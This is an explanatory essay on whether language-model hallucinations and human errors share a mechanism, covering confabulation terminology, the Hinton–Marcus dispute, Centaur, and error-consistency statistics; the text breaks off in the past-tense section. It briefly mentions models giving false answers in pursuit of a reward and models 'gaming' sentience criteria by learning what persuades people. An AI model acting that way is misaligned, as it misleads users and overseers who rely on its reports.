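# Do AI hallucinations and human errors come from the same processes?

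## What is being compared, and what would "the same process" mean?

A language model is a neural network, a large web of simple calculating units, that developers train on text to assign probabilities to what comes next. ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini run on such models. They answer questions fluently, but some of their answers are false. Researchers call a plausible false answer a hallucination. People also say false things in good faith, often confidently. Some researchers think the two kinds of error arise in the same way, while others think they are only superficially alike. The question is hard to settle partly because "the same way" can mean several things.

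### How a language model produces text

Developers split text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. The network takes in a sequence of tokens and estimates the probability that each token in its vocabulary comes next. Those probabilities depend on the network's weights, which are numbers that set how strongly each unit affects the units it feeds into. The weights start out random, so the early predictions are useless. The training program compares each prediction with the token that actually came next. The usual measure of error is −log p, where p is the probability the network gave to that token. This error shrinks to zero as p approaches 1 and grows without limit as p approaches 0. A method called backpropagation works out, for all the weights at once, whether slightly increasing or decreasing each one would have reduced the error. The program adjusts the weights slightly in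 those directions and continues with more text.

This first stage is pretraining. Post-training then adjusts the weights so that the model answers helpfully and correctly. Geoffrey Hinton, a computer scientist and cognitive psychologist who helped develop backpropagation, described one common method in a StarTalk interview (transcript in The Singju Post, 2026). Paid workers ask the model questions and rate its answers, and further training adjusts the weights to make highly rated kinds of answers more likely.

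The model computes probabilities for the next token, a program randomly picks one roughly in proportion to its probability, and the model runs again with that token added to the end. The information in an answer can come from the model's weights or its context. The weights are set by training and stay fixed during an ordinary conversation. The context is the text the model is given, including the user's question and any documents that came with it, plus the answer so far. If a user pastes in a train timetable, the model can copy the departure time from the context. Without the timetable, the model has to produce the time from its weights, which contain no timetable to consult. Hinton describes the weights as "a trillion real numbers and nobody quite knows how they work".

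*Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*, a 2024 paper in *Nature*, describes a model that was asked for the target of the cancer drug sotorasib. Given identical instructions, the model sometimes answered KRAS G12C, which is right, and sometimes KRAS G12D, which is wrong. The names differ only in their last letter. Suppose, using invented figures, that the model gives the C a probability of 70 percent and the D 30 percent. About three answers in ten will then be false, and they will read as smoothly as the correct ones.

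### Names for a false statement

As a computing term, "hallucination" first appeared in work on programs that sharpened blurred pictures, according to *Magnitude and Impact of Hallucinations in Tabular Synthetic Health Data*. It was a positive term then, because the programs were meant to add detail that the input lacked. It took on its present meaning with language models. This use looks odd to a psychiatrist. Smith, Greaves and Panch (2023) point out in *Hallucination or Confabulation?* that a hallucination is a sensory experience without an outside stimulus, and that a language model has no sensory experiences to mistake for real ones.

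We have more precise terms for human errors. Imagine a witness to a car crash who says that there was broken glass on the road when there was none. Her statement could have several causes, and the court transcript would read the same for each. She may have hallucinated, seeing a glitter with nothing there to cause it. She may have a false memory, like the eyewitnesses mentioned in *Does ChatGPT need a psychiatrist?* (De Boer, Ciampelli and colleagues, 2026), who "remember" shattered glass after someone asks how fast the cars were going when they smashed into each other. She may be lying to support an insurance claim. She may have made a slip, saying "glass" although she had the right word, "grass", ready. Or she may be confabulating, which means that she has no memory of the road surface but produces a detail that fits and believes it.

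Confabulation and false memory overlap. Clinicians use "confabulation" mostly for patients with severe memory loss, as in dementia, while Hinton uses it for almost any sincere but mistaken reconstruction. Both uses describe a false statement or memory with no intent to deceive and no awareness that it is false.

That is why many researchers prefer the word "confabulation" for models. Smith and colleagues think it suits text that a system generates from learned patterns and context, and that it implies neither perception nor consciousness. They acknowledge that it is less familiar and less vivid than "hallucination". De Boer and colleagues agree about text, but think "hallucination" better fits speech-recognition programs that transcribe words nobody spoke, because those programs at least start from sound.

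Papers disagree on what the new word, "confabulation", means. *ReFACT* (2025) reports that it is increasingly used for fluent, plausible text with subtle factual errors. The *Nature* paper uses it for wrong answers that are also arbitrary, meaning they change with irrelevant details such as the random seed, the number that fixes the program's random draws. *What Hallucinations Have We Measured?* (2026) uses it in nearly the opposite way, for cases where a model gives the wrong output whatever one changes at the time of asking, presumably because the relevant memory is missing or inaccessible. The sotorasib answer is a confabulation under the *Nature* definition but cannot be one under the 2026 definition.

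The two camps also disagree about how to classify wrong answers to the trick question of how many animals of each kind Moses took on the ark. Many people say "two" even though they know it was Noah, and models can make the same mistake. De Boer and colleagues list this among confabulations. *What Hallucinations Have We Measured?* classifies it separately, as a semantic illusion, because the knowledge is there but isn't used. Anyone who says that models confabulate just as people do therefore has to say which of these errors they mean.

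### Hinton and Marcus

The best-known dispute over the comparison began with a clip from a talk that Hinton gave in Toronto, apparently in October 2023. Gary Marcus transcribed it in *Deconstructing Geoffrey Hinton's weakest argument*. Hinton said that confabulations are "exactly what people do" and gave Marcus as an example. Marcus, an emeritus professor at New York University who has criticised neural networks for some three decades, had called the output of language models pastiche, a sort of glorified cut and paste. Hinton replied that the networks store weights and no text, so Marcus was confabulating when he made up how he thought they worked. This is a poor example, because a mistaken theory of neural networks is not a failed memory. If it counts as confabulation, so does nearly every honest error.

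Hinton made the case more carefully on StarTalk in 2026. He said that the brain doesn't store an event like a file. The event changes the strengths of connections between neurons, and remembering means using those connections to construct something like what happened. When people recall events from years ago, the result will seem plausible to them, but some details will be wrong, and they may feel no surer of the right details than of the wrong ones. He said chatbots work the same way, storing neither strings of words nor particular events and making them up when asked. He concluded that confabulation makes chatbots "much more like people, not less like people".

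Hinton's evidence on the human side is John Dean, the White House lawyer who testified under oath about Oval Office meetings during the Watergate scandal. Dean did not know that tapes existed. He put people in meetings they had not attended and attributed remarks to the wrong speakers, but his outline of the cover-up was correct. The psychologist Ulric Neisser's study of the case is valuable because most old memories cannot be checked against a recording. It supports the first half of Hinton's argument well, but it does not cover language models. Dean's errors also differ from a model's because he distorted events he had lived through, and a model has not attended the meetings it gets wrong.

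In his reply, from early 2024, Marcus describes how ChatGPT stated confidently, and without evidence, that he owned a pet chicken named Henrietta. He suspects that the system recombined scraps of text, since an illustrator named Gary Oswalt had worked on a book called *Henrietta Gets a Nest*. Marcus writes that he has never met a person who made up anything so outlandish except as a joke. People forget where they put their car keys, but they rarely invent things wholesale. He also cites what he calls one of the most important lessons of cognitive psychology, that many different mechanisms can cause any given pattern of behaviour or any given error.

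Marcus bases his remark about people on those he knows, and he exempts disorders such as schizophrenia. The exemption needs to be wider, since de Boer and colleagues describe detailed fabrications in patients with dementia and other severe memory impairments. Marcus still seems right that healthy people rarely invent a pet for a stranger. But his remark concerns the ChatGPT of two or three years ago, and de Boer and colleagues warn that any parallel with human thought depends on which generation of models is being considered. The principle about mechanisms doesn't depend on the Henrietta example, and it counts against Hinton's view even if people often make such things up.

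Hinton and Marcus disagree less about storage than they seem to. Marcus grants that networks do not literally keep their training texts, but says they can sometimes reproduce long stretches of them, citing the hundred examples in *The New York Times*'s lawsuit against OpenAI. Hinton's claim that models hold no text and Marcus's claim that they memorise some of it can both be true. An actor can likewise learn *Hamlet* by heart without having a copy of the play in his head. We therefore can't infer from the absence of a stored file that every answer is a loose reconstruction, or from word-perfect recall that a file exists.

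In a short explainer, *Humans versus Machines*, Marcus argued that people say untrue things because they lie, misremember, fail to think, take drugs or suffer from mental disorders. He argued that everything a language model says, true or false, comes from one process of reconstructing which words are likely in some context, and that the model cannot check its own work. Hinton could accept much of this, since in his account of Dean the true and false details also come from a single act of construction. Marcus's claim about checking is out of date, because developers now give models search tools and train them to work through problems in steps. The *Nature* paper also applies Marcus's own principle to the models. It separates arbitrary errors from the repetition of common misconceptions in the training data, from false answers in pursuit of a reward, and from systematic failures of reasoning,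 and treats these as distinct mechanisms that produce a similar symptom.

### Task, procedure and parts

Two shoppers and a cash register each add 27 and 15 dollars. The first shopper does it in her head by rounding 27 up to 30, adding 15 and subtracting 3. The register adds the numbers digit by digit in binary, carrying as it goes. Both get 42. They perform the same task with different procedures and different parts, a brain in one case and circuits in the other. The second shopper adds the numbers in columns on paper and carries the one. His procedure is close to the register's, though he uses a brain, as the first shopper does. Whether it is the same procedure depends on how finely one describes it, since he works in base ten and the register in base two.

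If the first shopper forgets to subtract the 3, and a clerk has entered the 27-dollar item in the register at 30 dollars, both totals come to 45. The same error has two unrelated causes, which illustrates Marcus's principle.

So "the same process" could be a claim about the task, the procedure or the parts. Nobody in this debate claims that the parts are the same. Hinton stresses how much they differ. A brain has roughly a hundred trillion connections and only two or three billion seconds to train them, while a large model has about a trillion connections and thousands of times more experience. This difference makes him suspect that brains do not learn by backpropagation. Smith and colleagues compare language models to a left hemisphere working without the right, but only as a metaphor.

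The tasks that people and models perform are alike, but only when described in fairly general terms. De Boer and colleagues find the likeness in what they call gap-filling and coherence-seeking, and they describe both brains and models as systems that draw inferences under uncertainty. But a witness is supposed to say what happened, whereas pretraining rewards a model for probable text, which is often true but sometimes false.

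The current disagreement is about procedure. In Hinton's account, both people and language models learn by changing connection strengths and use those strengths to build each answer afresh. De Boer and colleagues call the mechanisms "fundamentally different". People have episodic memory, which is memory of particular events they have lived through, and something like an editor that checks a recollection against other memories and the task at hand before they express it. On this view, people confabulate when the editor fails. Language models lack episodic memory, and recent ones show at most rudimentary self-monitoring.

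Hinton's description is probably true of both systems, but it covers accurate memories as well as false ones, and even riding a bicycle. It is therefore too general to explain why an error occurs on one occasion and not on another. Marcus's phrase "reconstructing likely words" describes what training rewards, but not the steps the trained weights carry out to produce those words. Cognitive scientists call two systems weakly equivalent if they give the same answers, and strongly equivalent if they also reach them by the same steps. Neither man's argument so far establishes whether humans and AI are strongly equivalent.

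Hinton and Marcus both use the comparison to support larger claims about language models. In the University of Bristol's *Richard Gregory Memorial Lecture* of June 2025, Hinton said that language models understand language "in much the same way as we do". A year later, in Big Technology's *Nobel Prize Winner Geoffrey Hinton on AI*, he said he believed they were already conscious. Marcus counts hallucinations among the signs that their understanding is superficial at best. If people and models err by the same process, the Henrietta error is no more evidence against a model's understanding than the errors in Dean's testimony are against Dean's. If their errors only look alike, Hinton loses some supporting evidence, but that doesn't prove Marcus right, because a system could in principle understand language through a process quite unlike the human one.

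## Does succeeding at the same tasks show the same mechanism?

Language models hold conversations, pass law exams and write working programs, which until a few years ago only people could do. This doesn't necessarily mean that they do these things the way people do. If they did, we would expect many of their mistakes to arise as ours do, since a process that produces right answers usually produces the wrong ones too. Decades ago, psychologists were tempted to infer from the success of far simpler programs that those programs worked the way people do.

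### ELIZA, PARRY and two kinds of equivalence

ELIZA, a program that Joseph Weizenbaum described in 1966, imitated the conversational style of a therapist. It fitted what the user typed into a template and used the template to produce a reply, so it might answer "I am worried about my son" with "Why are you worried about your son?" Some users were hard to convince that they weren't talking to a person, although Weizenbaum had not tried to make the program understand anything. Another program, PARRY, simulated a patient with paranoid schizophrenia, and its replies grew more paranoid as a conversation went on. When Colby and colleagues asked psychiatrists in 1972 to compare PARRY's conversations with those of real patients, the psychiatrists could not reliably tell them apart. The textbook chapter *Using Functional Analysis to Explain Cognition* presents ELIZA as a warning that a program can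 pass for human for the wrong reasons.

In 1984 the cognitive scientist Zenon Pylyshyn spelled out what strong equivalence requires beyond the matching outputs of weak equivalence: the same algorithm, built from the same basic operations. Buller, in *Confirmation and the Computational Paradigm*, discusses a computer that turns the numbers 1 to 6 into 1, 2, 3, 4, 5 and 126. One program that does this computes

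(n − 1)(n − 2)(n − 3)(n − 4)(n − 5) + n.

For any n from 1 to 5, one of the brackets is zero, so only the final n remains. For 6, the brackets multiply to 120, and adding 6 gives 126. Another program computes the same product but then adds 2n − n instead of n. The two programs give the same output for every number, so they are weakly equivalent. They are not strongly equivalent, because the second program doubles n and then subtracts n, while the first has no corresponding step. Such extra steps can be added without limit, so for any program that gives the right outputs, there are indefinitely many other programs that give them too.

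Someone who had tried only the numbers 1 to 5 would have thought that the computer repeats its input. That guess is not even weakly equivalent to the real program, yet it passes all five tests. Researchers who compare models with people face the same problem, because they can test only a sample of inputs. Millière and Buckner (2024) describe an example in *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models*. GPT-3, an OpenAI model from 2020, did about as well as nine-year-olds on short stories that test whether the reader can keep track of a character's false belief. Another researcher then made small changes to the stories that still required the reader to reason about a false belief, and the model did much worse. Its training text almost certainly included stories like the originals. Newer models may well pass the altered stories, but GPT-3's score on the originals still wouldn't show that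 it tracked false beliefs the way children do.

Psychologists test for more than weak equivalence by measuring side effects of a procedure, such as how long it takes. In a 1966 experiment by Saul Sternberg, people saw a list of one to six digits, then a single digit, and had to say whether it had been on the list. They could check the remembered digits in order and stop at a match, or check them all before answering. Both procedures give the same answers, but people who stopped at a match would respond faster when the matching digit came early in the list. Sternberg found that each extra digit slowed people down, while the position of the match made no difference. This suggests that they check the whole list. Pylyshyn also counted errors among the useful side effects, since they can reveal differences between procedures that give the same right answers.

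### Different machinery for the same job

Different mechanisms can do the same job, a possibility philosophers call multiple realizability. *Multiple Realizability and the Rise of Deep Learning* (McGrath and Russin, 2024) explains it with chess, which people can play on a wooden board, with coconuts in the sand or on a screen. A piece is a pawn because of where it starts and how it may move, whatever it is made of. Many philosophers think that beliefs and memories are also defined by their role rather than their material, and that a machine could in principle have them.

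This idea does not favour either side of the dispute between Hinton and Marcus. If different parts can carry out the same procedure, Marcus can't refute Hinton by pointing out that a model runs on silicon. But a model's performance doesn't establish that it shares a procedure with humans, as Hinton claims, because different procedures can accomplish the same task. Kodner, Payne and Heinz (2023), in *Why Linguistics Will Thrive in the 21st Century*, say that we can learn roughly as much about human language from language models as we can about how birds fly from aeroplanes. They also quantify the gap in experience that Hinton mentioned. A child hears at most about ten million tokens a year, so it would take a child 30,000 years to hear the 300 billion that GPT-3 was trained on. This gap doesn't prove that the finished systems use different procedures.

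McGrath and Russin reject the view that multiple realizability makes hardware irrelevant to the study of the mind. Someone who didn't know the rules of chess could notice that the eight pieces in the front row have the same size and shape, and guess correctly that they all move alike. We don't know the rules of human memory either, so looking inside brains and models can help even if the same rules could run on different hardware.

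### Guest and Martin's analysis

Guest and Martin (2023), in *On Logical Inference over Brains, Behaviour, and Artificial Neural Networks*, wrote out in formal logic an argument they found throughout the research that compares neural networks with brains. In plain words it goes like this:

- If a model's output correlates with human behaviour or brain activity, the model does what humans do.
- This model's output correlates with human behaviour or brain activity.
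- Therefore, this model does what humans do.

They use "does what humans do" to mean "works by the same mechanism". The argument has the form "if P then Q; P; therefore Q" (modus ponens). It is valid, so if both premises are true, the conclusion must be true.

The problem is the first premise, which Guest and Martin think nobody believes once it is stated openly. A clockwork clock and a digital clock show the same time, but you can't learn about gears by opening the digital one. Correlations can also arise between unconnected things. Guest and Martin cite a cautionary paper whose author found that the activity of neurons in a mouse's brain correlated with the price of a cryptocurrency.

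Researchers believe that if a model works as people do, its output will correlate with theirs. But concluding from such a correlation that the model works as people do is the fallacy of affirming the consequent ("if Q then P; P; therefore Q"). If it has rained, the street is wet, but a wet street doesn't prove that it has rained, because someone may have washed it.

Guest and Martin support their diagnosis with cases where models and people diverge. For example, engineers can alter a photograph of a panda so slightly that people notice nothing, but an image-recognition network will label it a gibbon. Anyone who accepted the first premise could conclude by modus tollens that, because the network does not do what humans do, its output does not correlate with human behaviour. Researchers rarely argue this way. They usually say that the network needs different training or an extra mechanism.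 They also don't count it against a model that its memory is far better than a person's.

The backward argument would lead to a false conclusion, because researchers have already measured the correlation.

Researchers are therefore right not to draw that conclusion. But this shows that they don't accept the first premise, so they can't rely on it when a model does well.

### Could the argument work as a matter of probability?

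Much good reasoning has the form that Guest and Martin criticise. A doctor who sees a typical measles rash concludes that the child probably has measles, although other things can cause a rash. Guest and Martin accept that inference to the best explanation has the same logical form as affirming the consequent. They reply that this kind of inference works only if there are good explanations to choose from, and they doubt that research on brains and neural networks has any yet. They add that putting "probably" in front of a conclusion doesn't help if nothing in the world supports the link.

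So a match between a model and people can be evidence, and its strength depends on how likely the match would be without a shared mechanism. Bayes' rule gives the size of the effect:

odds after the match = odds before × P(match if the mechanism is shared) / P(match if it is not).

Suppose, with invented figures, that a shared mechanism starts with a 20 percent chance of being true and would produce the match 90 percent of the time. If other mechanisms would produce the match 60 percent of the time, the chance of a shared mechanism rises only to about 27 percent. If they would produce it 1 percent of the time, the chance rises to about 96 percent.

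Cao and Yamins (2021), in *Explanatory models in neuroscience*, give a reason to think that systems with different mechanisms are sometimes very unlikely to succeed at the same task. Their "contravariance principle" holds that the harder a task is, the fewer ways there are to do it, so any two systems that succeed are more likely to be alike. They call task A harder than task B if everything that solves A also solves B. Many networks could tell two simple shapes apart on a grey background, but far fewer could sort photographs of real scenes into a thousand categories, and those few probably have more in common.

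Cao and Yamins draw their main evidence from vision. Computer scientists trained networks to label photographs, without using brain data. The networks' intermediate layers still predicted how neurons in several visual areas of monkeys' brains would respond to new images. Untrained networks, shallower networks and layers that corresponded to the wrong brain area predicted these responses less well. Cao and Yamins argue that such a match would be very unlikely if the networks and the brain had nothing important in common.

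Yamins and Nayebi (2026) turned the principle into theorems in *Contravariance Theory*. They consider two layered networks that are "minimal", which roughly means that no layer contains redundant units. Suppose that a linear conversion, which only rescales, mixes and shifts numbers, turns the activity of one network's last layer into that of the other's. Then, with vanishingly rare exceptions, the units in the earlier layers must match one to one, though their order and scale may differ. This is roughly because each unit bends its input, and a linear conversion can't create or remove a bend. Every bend in one network therefore needs a matching bend in the other, and the same reasoning applies layer by layer back towards the input.

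The theorems make the reply to Guest and Martin much stronger in principle, but they are hard to apply to language models and people. Yamins and Nayebi leave open whether real brains and trained networks are close enough to minimal. The theorems also concern two solutions to the same task. Yamins and Nayebi expect far less similarity between networks trained on different tasks about the same world, and predicting text is a different task from remembering what happened. Cao and Yamins likewise expect similar solutions only to the extent that two systems perform the same tasks with the same resources.

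Hallucinations are most puzzling on tasks that are easy in Cao and Yamins's sense. Giving the year of a battle is easy in this sense because a printed table can do it. When a model gets the year right, we therefore learn very little about how it did so.

### Centaur

Centaur is the most ambitious attempt so far to match human behaviour with a language model. To build it, Binz, Akata and colleagues (*Centaur*, 2024) started from Meta's Llama 3.1 70B. They wrote out 160 psychology experiments as text, including gambling games, memory tests and learning tasks, together with more than ten million choices by about 60,000 participants. They kept Llama's weights fixed and trained a set of new ones, equal to 0.15 percent of the original number, to predict the participants' choices. The training ignored errors in predicting the instructions. The final version of the paper appeared in *Nature* in July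 2025 as *A foundation model to predict and capture human cognition*.

The team held back a tenth of the participants for testing. Centaur typically gave the choice a person made a probability of about 64 percent, compared with 56 percent for the original Llama and 57 percent for cognitive models that psychologists had designed for particular tasks. (The average errors, measured as −log p, where p is the probability given to the person's choice, were 0.44, 0.58 and 0.56.) Centaur predicted choices better than the specialised models in all but one experiment.

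Centaur also did well on experiments that were not in its training data. It predicted choices in a familiar game after the story had changed from spaceships to magic carpets, and in a game with three slot machines. The slot-machine result is less impressive because the training data included similar games with two options and with more than three. In another test, Centaur predicted people's moves in economic games with 64 percent accuracy, but an artificial player's moves with only 35 percent accuracy. Human participants had also been worse at predicting the artificial player.

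These are strong predictive results, but the averages are weak evidence about mechanism. Llama, without any training on the experiments, scored almost as well as the specialised models, which psychologists had built around explicit theories of how people choose. If such different kinds of model can score nearly the same, we can't use a somewhat better score to identify the mechanism people use.

Jeffrey Bowers, a cognitive scientist at the University of Bristol, called the AI model Centaur "absurd" in a July 2025 *Science* news story (reposted by Kritik Bakis as *Researchers claim their AI model simulates the human mind*). He and his colleagues found that it could recall up to 256 digits, while people can usually recall about seven. They could also prompt it to respond in 1 millisecond, which no person can do. According to lecture slides from the University of Edinburgh, Centaur predicted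 human responses well on memory tests with lists of a certain length, but with longer lists it either kept every item or lost them all, while people usually remember some of the items.

This is like Buller's computer, which seems to repeat its input until someone tries the number 6. Centaur is not even weakly equivalent to a person. Its failure on digit lists doesn't show that it works differently in a gambling game, but memory matters there too. A person has to remember which machine paid out, and sometimes forgets, while Centaur has every earlier round in its context. If it predicts choices that people make because they forgot, it presumably does so without forgetting anything.

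Binz defends Centaur mostly on the grounds that it is useful. He told *Science* that researchers could use it to try out experiments before recruiting people, or to develop new theories. Neither use requires it to work as people do. *Not Even Wrong* (2025) makes a similar distinction, arguing that Centaur is a model of behaviour and not of cognition, because it proposes no mechanisms. However, Binz and colleagues also call it a step towards a unified theory of cognition, and good predictions are not enough to support that claim. They had not answered Live Science's questions about a later study suggesting that Centaur had mainly memorised patterns when its article *Can AI really simulate human thinking* was published.

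The Centaur paper's best evidence about mechanism comes from brain scans. Although Centaur never trained on brain data, its internal activity was better than Llama's at predicting the brain activity of 94 people playing one of the games. This is harder to dismiss than a match in choices, but it shows only that Centaur's activity contains relevant information, not that the model uses it. Millière and Buckner compare this kind of evidence to throwing block letters into a pond. With good enough instruments, someone might work out the word from the ripples, but that wouldn't mean the pond was using the word for anything.

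### The gaming problem

Centaur matches people partly because its developers trained it to. The philosophers Kristin Andrews and Jonathan Birch describe a similar difficulty in judging whether an AI system has feelings. Their example, in an essay carried by YFile (2023), is LaMDA, a Google language model that one of the company's engineers thought might be sentient. When a person describes being afraid, we normally take it as evidence of fear. But LaMDA's training text was full of descriptions of feelings, and of clues to which ones people find believable, so we should expect it to describe feelings convincingly whether or not it has any. Birch calls this "gaming" the criteria, which in this sense requires no intention to deceive. In Built In's *Testing for Sentience in AI*, he asks whether the signs are there because the system is sentient or because it has learned how to persuade us.

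The same problem applies to memory. A witness who says "I can still picture the glass on the road" usually says it because she seems to remember a scene. A language model can produce the same sentence because witnesses in its training text talk that way. Training on human text makes such a match likely even without a shared mechanism, so the match is weaker evidence of one. The vision networks are better evidence because nobody had trained them to resemble a brain. For models like Centaur, *Taming the Centaur(s) with LAPITHS* (2026) recommends examining the training data carefully before interpreting the performance.

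Andrews and Birch also consider what output from a language model would count as evidence. They imagine a model that keeps writing about its own feelings whatever the prompt, even when a user asks for advertising copy. That would be surprising from a system that imitates what a person would normally write in reply.

The gaming problem weakens the evidence for a shared mechanism without providing evidence against one. People also learn from others how to talk about their memories, and that doesn't make their memories fake. A model might learn to imitate human text by acquiring some of the procedures people used to write it. The contravariance principle would predict this if there were no easier way, and whether there is one will differ from task to task. Mistakes may be more informative than successes because the task doesn't call for them, but human text contains plenty of mistakes, and a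 model can learn to copy those too.

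## Are shared errors better evidence than shared successes?

A girl works out 52 − 38 and writes 26 instead of 14. She has probably taken the smaller digit from the larger in each column, since 8 − 2 is 6 and 5 − 3 is 2. Her teacher can check by asking her for 71 − 25, where that method gives 54 and the right answer is 46. If she writes 54, he knows a good deal about how she subtracts. If she had got both problems right, he would know much less, because she could have borrowed a ten or counted up from the smaller number.

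Every sound method of working out 52 − 38 gives 14, so two pupils who both write 14 may have worked in quite different ways. But different faulty methods usually give different wrong answers, so if both pupils write 26, they probably went wrong in the same way. Hinton's comparison of chatbots with John Dean relies on a similar intuition.

### By-products of a procedure

The 26 the girl wrote is an unintended by-product of her method. Allen Newell and Herbert Simon, who pioneered computer models of human problem solving, called such by-products second-order effects. *Using Functional Analysis to Explain Cognition* describes how psychologists use these effects to test for strong equivalence and lists the three kinds of evidence that Pylyshyn recommended: relative difficulty, intermediate states and errors.

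Models can be compared with people on relative difficulty. A model that works as people do should have more trouble with the same problems. People spot a red circle among green ones at a glance, however many green ones there are. But they take longer to find a red circle among red squares and green circles as the number of shapes grows. A program that found the red circle equally fast in both cases would do the task, but probably not the way people do.

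Intermediate states are the stages someone passes through on the way to an answer. Newell and Simon asked people to think aloud while solving puzzles such as DONALD + GERALD = ROBERT, in which each letter stands for a digit and D is 5. They broke one person's attempt into 238 steps and wrote a program with 14 rules that reproduced about 80 percent of them. The match is close, but they had derived the rules from the same person's remarks.

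The classic evidence from errors concerns short-term memory. In 1964 the psychologist R. Conrad showed people short series of letters and asked them to write the letters down from memory. When they got a letter wrong, they tended to write one that sounded like it, such as B for V, even though V looks more like X. They had only seen the letters, so they had apparently turned them into something like sounds to remember them. Conrad could not have learned this from correct answers, because someone who remembered the shapes would have written the same letters.

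In 1966, Alan Baddeley also found that people confused similar-sounding words in short-term memory. Words with similar meanings caused far less confusion there, but did cause errors in long-term memory. In another experiment, people wrongly recognised a sentence they had never seen if it meant the same as something they had read. These errors suggest that short-term and long-term memory hold words in different forms.

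Even the direction of an error can be informative. People who glimpse a letter mistake E for F more often than F for E. To explain this, Dawson and Harshman proposed in 1986 that people recognise a letter by gathering its strokes one after another. Missing the bottom stroke of an E would leave an F, but mistaking an F for an E would require adding a stroke that isn't there.

These errors rule out some explanations but not others. Conrad's result counts against the idea that people remember letters as pictures, but letters that sound alike also take similar mouth movements to say. The confusions he found therefore can't show on their own whether people remember the sound of a letter or how to say it.

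### How much is a shared error worth?

Bayes' rule applies to shared errors just as it does to shared successes. Suppose, with invented figures, that two systems have a 10 percent chance of using the same process, or odds of 1 to 9.

| Evidence | Probability if same process | Probability if different process | Chance of same process afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both succeed | 0.95 | 0.90 | 10.5% |
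| Both make a peculiar error | 0.80 | 0.05 | 64% |
| Both make that error, but copying could also produce it | 0.80 | 0.60 | 13% |
| One makes the peculiar error and the other does not | 0.20 | 0.95 | 2% |

The peculiar error is 16 times as likely under one kind of process as under the other (0.80 / 0.05), so it raises the odds from 1:9 to 16:9, or a 64 percent chance. The shared success hardly changes the odds, because both kinds of process would very probably produce it.

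The shared error is good evidence of a shared process only because other processes would rarely produce it. If they produced it 60 percent of the time, it would be little better evidence than the shared success. A shared success can also be strong evidence when the task is hard in the way Cao and Yamins have in mind.

Copying is a serious alternative explanation when a language model makes the same error as people. A teacher who finds the same strange mistake in two exam papers suspects that one pupil copied the other. Ong (2024), in *GPT-ology, Computational Models, Silicon Sampling*, raises this problem for a well-known human error. After reading a description of a woman called Linda, people tend to judge that she is more likely to be a feminist bank teller than a bank teller. This can't be right, since every feminist bank teller is a bank teller. GPT-3 made the same mistake, but psychologists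 had been writing about Linda for decades, so the model might have learned the answer from their papers. Ong adds that the wording of the prompt might also be responsible.

The last row of the table shows that a missing error can count heavily against a shared process. If people reliably make a mistake because of how they remember, a system that remembers the same way should make it too. But researchers have to be sure the system faced the same difficulty. A language model usually has the list of letters in its context, and a person who could look at the list wouldn't confuse B with V either.

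### When is an error diagnostic?

An error is diagnostic of a process if it is likely when that process is at work and unlikely otherwise. The girl's 26 is a good example, because her method predicts exactly that answer and also predicts what she will write for 71 − 25. The explanation that she isn't good at subtraction would predict only that she gets some answers wrong. Similarly, the claim that both systems reconstruct what is plausible predicts that people and models will say false things, but not which ones.

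Researchers need to predict which human errors a model will share before they look for matches. Suppose a model with a quite different process would share any particular human error 5 percent of the time. A researcher who tested it for 100 human errors would find about five matches. If she published only those five, each would look like a striking resemblance.

A shared error suggests a shared process only if the question itself didn't cause the error. If a photograph is so dark that nobody can make out the cat in it, people and a computer will both fail to recognise the cat, whatever their methods. Likewise, a badly worded question may suggest the same wrong answer to any competent reader.

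Copying is harder to rule out. Researchers can alter a familiar problem, as one did with the false-belief stories given to GPT-3, or invent a new one, and see whether the error persists. If it does, the model is not repeating an answer from its training data. It may still have learned the general tendency to make such errors from human writing, and researchers would then have to determine whether it follows the same steps the writers did.

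A pattern of several errors is usually better evidence than one error, provided that they don't all have the same source. If a model learned a hundred versions of the Linda problem from the same discussions, its errors on them are not a hundred independent pieces of evidence. Psychologists who study animals look for a signature, meaning a whole pattern of errors and limits, for much the same reason.

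### Counting shared errors

If two systems take the same test, we can also ask whether they fail on the same items. *Beyond accuracy* (Geirhos, Meding and Wichmann, 2020) presents a measure of this called error consistency. It uses Cohen's kappa (κ), an older statistic for agreement between two raters, to compare which items each system gets right and wrong.

Suppose that two systems answer the same 100 questions and each gets 90 right. If their errors were unrelated, we would expect both to be right on 81 questions (0.9 × 0.9) and both to be wrong on one (0.1 × 0.1). They would therefore agree on 82 questions by chance, where "agree" means that both are right or both are wrong. Now suppose that they actually agree on 94. This means that seven of each system's ten errors are on questions that the other also gets wrong. The formula is

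κ = (observed agreement − agreement expected by chance) / (1 − agreement expected by chance),

which here gives (0.94 − 0.82) / (1 − 0.82) = 0.67. A κ of 1 would mean that the two systems always failed on the same questions, and 0 that they did so no more often than chance would predict.

The correction for chance matters most when both systems are accurate. If each got 97 of 100 questions right and they agreed on 94, they would have no errors in common, and κ would be slightly below zero. Two systems that accurate would agree on about 94 percent of questions even if their errors were unrelated.

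Geirhos and colleagues used the measure to compare people with image-recognition networks. Some of their pictures combined the shape of one object with the surface texture of another, such as a cat with an elephant's skin. Ten people saw each picture for a fifth of a second and chose among 16 categories. Their errors were moderately consistent with one another, with an average κ of 0.33. The average between people and a standard network, ResNet-50, was only 0.07. The networks' errors were much more consistent with one another than people's were, even when the networks' designs differed greatly, and κ for one pair was 0.79.

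The result for a network called CORnet-S is particularly relevant to the argument from brain activity, because its designers modelled it on the primate visual system and it led a ranking based largely on how well networks predict the activity of real neurons. Yet its κ with people was 0.07, the same as ResNet-50's. A network can therefore predict brain activity well and still fail on different pictures from the ones that people get wrong. These networks are at least six years old, so we can't infer from these figures how current models would do, but we can make the same calculation for a language model and a person who answer the same questions.

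κ has limits as a test of mechanism. It records only whether an answer is wrong, so a person who takes a cat for a dog agrees perfectly with a network that takes it for a clock. It also rises if some pictures are hard for everyone. Geirhos and colleagues accept that consistent errors are not sufficient to show that two systems use the same strategy, since the systems may be only weakly equivalent.

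They do regard consistent errors as necessary, and conclude that systems with a κ of zero can't be using the same strategy. This is too strong. Two copies of a system with the same 10 percent chance of a random slip on every question would work in exactly the same way, but their κ would be zero on average. This matters for language models because they can answer the same question differently each time, as in the sotorasib example. A fair test would compare how often each system fails on each question over many attempts, and would use the consistency between two people, or two runs of the same model, as a baseline.

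### The past-tense debate

Psychologists and linguists had a similar argument about a neural network forty years ago. Children learning English often begin with correct past tenses, such as "came" and "went". Later they also say "comed" and "goed", and sometimes "wented", and take years to stop. Their accuracy on irregular verbs falls and then rises again with age, in a U shape. Adults don't say "goed", so children can't have copied it from them. In 1958 Jean Berko found that children would also form the past tense of an invented verb, saying "ricked" for "rick". Many researchers concluded that children learn a rule, "add -ed", and for a while apply it too widely.

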